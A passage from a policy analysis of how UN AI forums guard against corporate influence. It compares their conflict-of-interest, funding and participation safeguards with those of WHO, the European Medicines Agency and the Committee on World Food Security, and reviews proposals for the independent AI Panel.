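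Both bodies also act on what they learn. The European agency sorts experts by how serious their interests are and bars some of them from certain work. Someone currently employed by a drug company may answer questions as an expert witness but may not join the discussion that follows. Vettorazzi's case suggests that a declaration has little effect if nobody reviews it. WHO could have asked who paid for the fungicide reviews, but it also needed someone with the authority to replace the adviser.

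The Panel falls between these systems. Its members must declare their interests, but the General Assembly doesn't require the UN to publish the declarations. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel's first report contained none. Readers can therefore find out that a member works for a technology company but not whether a professor on the Panel holds shares in one.

### Separate channels for business and civil society

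The Committee on World Food Security, which small farmers' groups preferred to the Food Systems Summit, lets companies take part but keeps them separate from civil society. After food prices rose sharply in 2007 and 2008, governments reformed the committee and invited civil society and business to each set up their own organisation, called a mechanism.

Each mechanism chooses its own speakers and agrees on its own positions. Both may speak in debates and suggest wording while governments negotiate, but only governments decide. The reform gave civil society four seats and business one on the advisory group that helped prepare the committee's work.

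This arrangement prevents two problems that are hard to avoid when a forum has a single category of "stakeholders". A company can't pose as a community group, because the real community groups would have to admit it to their mechanism. Organisers also can't pick only friendly campaigners, as they easily could on a body like the AI for Good Global Commission, where a secretariat chooses who joins.

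The evidence that this safeguard works comes from case histories. Groups of small farmers and fishers helped to shape the committee's 2012 guidelines on the ownership and use of land, fisheries and forests. In 2021 the civil society mechanism refused to endorse the committee's guidelines on food systems and nutrition. Its refusal showed governments that the main groups of small producers were unhappy, which individual complaints from a hundred organisations might not have done. These cases don't show what either text would have looked like without the mechanisms.

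Running a mechanism takes money for travel, translation and staff, and donors have to supply much of it for small farmers. Business groups have objected to having fewer seats. The greatest weakness is that governments and UN officials can hold the important discussion elsewhere, as they did in 2021 by organising the Food Systems Summit outside the committee.

The Dialogue has no such mechanisms. Its stakeholders can submit papers, apply to speak and help to chair thematic sessions, but the UN and the co-chairs decide whom to select. At a meeting in Geneva on 8 July 2026, 180 people from campaign groups, universities, governments and companies discussed how the first Dialogue had gone. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that they wanted clearer selection criteria and could not see how their contributions had shaped the results.

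The UN could fix the last problem fairly easily. The IPCC publishes the comments that experts send on its drafts, with the authors' reply to each one. If the Dialogue's co-chairs did the same for the main requests from each group, outsiders could compare what companies and campaigners asked for with what each got, and read the stated reason. The co-chairs would have to group similar requests because of the number of submissions.

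### How the UN and ITU choose business partners

The UN has had general guidelines on working with companies since 2000 and last revised them in 2015. They advise UN bodies against partnering with companies that are complicit in human rights abuses or that make landmines or cluster bombs. Each body still does its own checks.

Under ITU's founding treaties, the Secretary-General may accept voluntary contributions if the conditions attached to them are consistent with ITU's purposes, and must report the origin and intended use of each one to the Council. Outsiders can see what China Telecom or Deloitte paid because of this rule. But the rule doesn't require a check of the giver's record, so ITU could accept money from a company with a history of selling spyware to police states if the company asked for nothing improper in return.

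ITU's brochure for the 2025 Summit sets no conditions on who may become a sponsor. To show potential sponsors what kind of audience they would meet, it gives examples of participating organisations, including Philip Morris.

This doesn't mean that Philip Morris sponsored the Summit. Thousands of people attend, and ITU did not charge for ordinary passes at the time. The tobacco treaty also applies to governments' tobacco policies, not to a telecoms agency's AI conference. But WHO, a partner of the Summit, refuses all dealings with the industry, and the Global Compact does not admit tobacco makers. In 2017, eight years before ITU used the company's name as a selling point, the UN's Economic and Social Council encouraged UN bodies to adopt their own policies against tobacco industry interference.

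The example is minor, but it suggests that ITU doesn't check its participants against the policies of other UN bodies. Excluding a cigarette company would also do an AI conference little harm, because the conference could learn nearly all the same things about AI from another large manufacturer.

### What the four AI forums have

The table shows which of these safeguards the AI forums had in late 2026. It relies on resolution 79/325 for the Dialogue and the Panel, on ITU's brochure and accounts for the Summit, and on the membership list and public description of the Commission. "Unclear" means these documents don't show whether a forum had the safeguard.

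| Safeguard | Dialogue | Panel | Summit | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on particular industries | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unclear |
| Checks on a company's record | Partial | Partial | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ban on company money for advice or standards | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unclear |
| Public record of contributions | Partial | Partial | Present | Unclear |
| Declarations of interests | Absent | Partial | Unclear | Unclear |
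| Limits on companies' part in decisions | Present | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Separate channel for civil society | Partial | Absent | Unclear | Unclear |

The Dialogue does best on decisions, because only governments will decide the "common understandings" in New York. The Panel is rated "partial" because of its two-member limit. ITU decides the Summit's programme, though sponsors design their own workshops. On the Commission, companies hold most of the seats and one of the two chairs.

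The Summit does better than the Panel on funding disclosure because ITU publishes the amounts and the UN doesn't. The checks on companies' records are "partial" for the two General Assembly bodies. The UN's general guidelines cover companies that might fund them, but the resolution adds no specific checks and encourages companies to contribute.

The UN's AI forums differ most from WHO in the row on money for advice. No company has funded the Panel so far, but the resolution would allow an AI developer to pay for part of an assessment of its own industry if the UN made the contribution public. WHO would have to refuse that money. A sentence in the Panel's working methods could bar such contributions without action by the General Assembly.

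The Commission may have so many unclear entries only because it is new. ITU's next yearly accounts should show any contributions to the Commission from 2026. Campaigners have asked for a regular way to inform the Commission's work, and ITU could answer that request and publish its rules on interests before the commissioners meet again.

### Proposals for the Panel

Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden propose five measures to protect the Panel's independence from companies and governments. The Panel could adopt three of them by itself. It would publish how it assesses evidence, chooses priorities and makes decisions when members disagree. It would release meeting summaries, the evidence it received and its replies to expert feedback. It would also present competing views side by side, whereas the first report offered a broad consensus and noted that "no member endorses every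 point".

The other two measures depend on governments and the UN Secretariat. One is to publish every member's interests and the amount and conditions of every donation, with a standing committee to decide when a member should step aside from a topic. The other is to have donors pay into a common pool and to separate the Panel's scientific work from its secretariat, which is part of the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office has its own policies to promote.

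The proposed standing committee has the best support, since the climate panel and the European Medicines Agency both found that somebody has to act on declarations of interest. Publishing summaries of the Panel's meetings would help researchers trace how a sentence changed, but members might speak less freely and settle difficult points in private messages. Publishing the evidence and replies without recording who argued what would avoid most of that risk.

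Pooled funding would stop donors from paying for the chapters they like, but donors tend to give less when they can't choose what they fund. The Panel depends on donors, so it might have to accept some earmarked money at first and publish the terms.

Tucker and colleagues also point to a form of influence that rules on membership and funding would not cover. The Panel warns in its report that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, yet its claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. If a company tests its own model and publishes a high score that the Panel then repeats, the company has influenced a UN assessment without nominating a member or paying for anything.

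The Panel can't avoid using companies' own test results, because companies often test models before anyone else has access. But it could state, for each figure, who ran the test, whether anyone has repeated it, and whether the company could choose which results to publish. Doctors who summarise drug trials already note which ones a manufacturer paid for.

### Proposals for company participation

In the same paper as its survey, the Center on International Cooperation at New York University proposes role-based participation, independently assessable reporting and structural accountability as principles for dealing with companies. They are meant to settle in advance what access each company gets, what information it must provide and what it is accountable for.

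A UN forum could apply the first principle by stating why each company is there. For example, a cloud provider might come to the Dialogue to explain how much computing power is available in Africa. It would answer questions on that subject but not help choose the next year's themes. At present a company can take part as an expert, a sponsor and a commissioner in the same week, and listeners may not know which role it is speaking in.

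Reports that outsiders can check would fix the main fault of the Global Compact's yearly reports, which is that nobody verifies them. If a company promises to publish the results of a named safety test within 30 days of every release, outsiders can check whether it did. The Commission could refuse vaguer promises, such as one to support trustworthy AI.

Under structural accountability, the rules would trigger consequences without anyone having to complain. If a commissioner's company missed two reports, for example, its seat could lapse automatically. The Compact already penalizes late reports automatically, and the threat is credible because nobody has to judge the company's conduct. An automatic penalty would be much harder to write for a report that was on time but misleading.

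These principles are untested, and they would work best where members value their place enough to fear losing it. That is probably true of a seat on the Commission, but a company can easily replace a stand at the Summit with one at another trade fair, and ITU has a reason not to punish companies that pay it.

### Whether AI forums can afford to keep companies out

The main objection to stricter safeguards is that they suit tobacco much better than AI. Doctors gave governments all the evidence they needed about smoking, but much of what governments need to know about advanced AI is held by the companies that build it. *Opening Multilateralism* (2025), by Global Partners Digital, a group that often criticises companies, calls outside expertise, including that of business, indispensable to UN bodies that deal with digital policy. An earlier paper from the Center on International Cooperation,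 *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, warned that both governments and firms suffer when public authority and private ability remain disconnected.

The objection holds against a complete ban. If the Dialogue shut out every AI company, it would know less about how developers test their models, and the companies would take their views to governments privately. A rule like Article 5.3 also depends on the belief that an industry's interests can't be reconciled with public health. Most governments in the Dialogue want more AI, so they would not accept such a rule.

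But most of the safeguards on this list restrict what companies may do while still letting them speak. WHO's framework allows hearings, in which a company presents evidence and answers questions but doesn't join the debate. WHO's cancer research agency invites some experts with conflicts of interest as "invited specialists". They can explain their data to the scientists who assess whether a substance causes cancer, but they don't draft the assessment or take part in the final judgement.

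The Panel could do the same by making invited specialists of the four members whom Oweke counted as working mainly for large American technology companies. It would keep their knowledge and lose only their part in writing the conclusions. The drawback is that experts notice colleagues' technical misunderstandings while drafting. If the same specialists reviewed the full draft and the Panel published their comments, the review would catch many such mistakes.

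The objection also doesn't justify paid access. A company's knowledge of its models doesn't depend on whether it bought a diamond package, and the most useful engineer may work for a start-up that can't afford one. ITU could invite that engineer to a governance lunch for free. If sponsors paid only for the hall and interpretation, the Summit would raise less money but would miss very little information.

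A stronger version of the objection is that companies might stop sharing what they know if a forum gave them less in return, and the UN can't compel them to share it. A developer that lost its seat on the Commission could decide that briefing the Panel was no longer worth a senior engineer's time. WHO's experience offers little guidance here, because drug companies need approval from regulators and must give them data anyway.

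Governments, not the UN, are beginning to impose similar duties on AI companies. The Panel does not have to offer anyone a seat to read the safety frameworks that California's law makes public. It could ask for private information, such as failed safety tests, from the national regulators entitled to see it.
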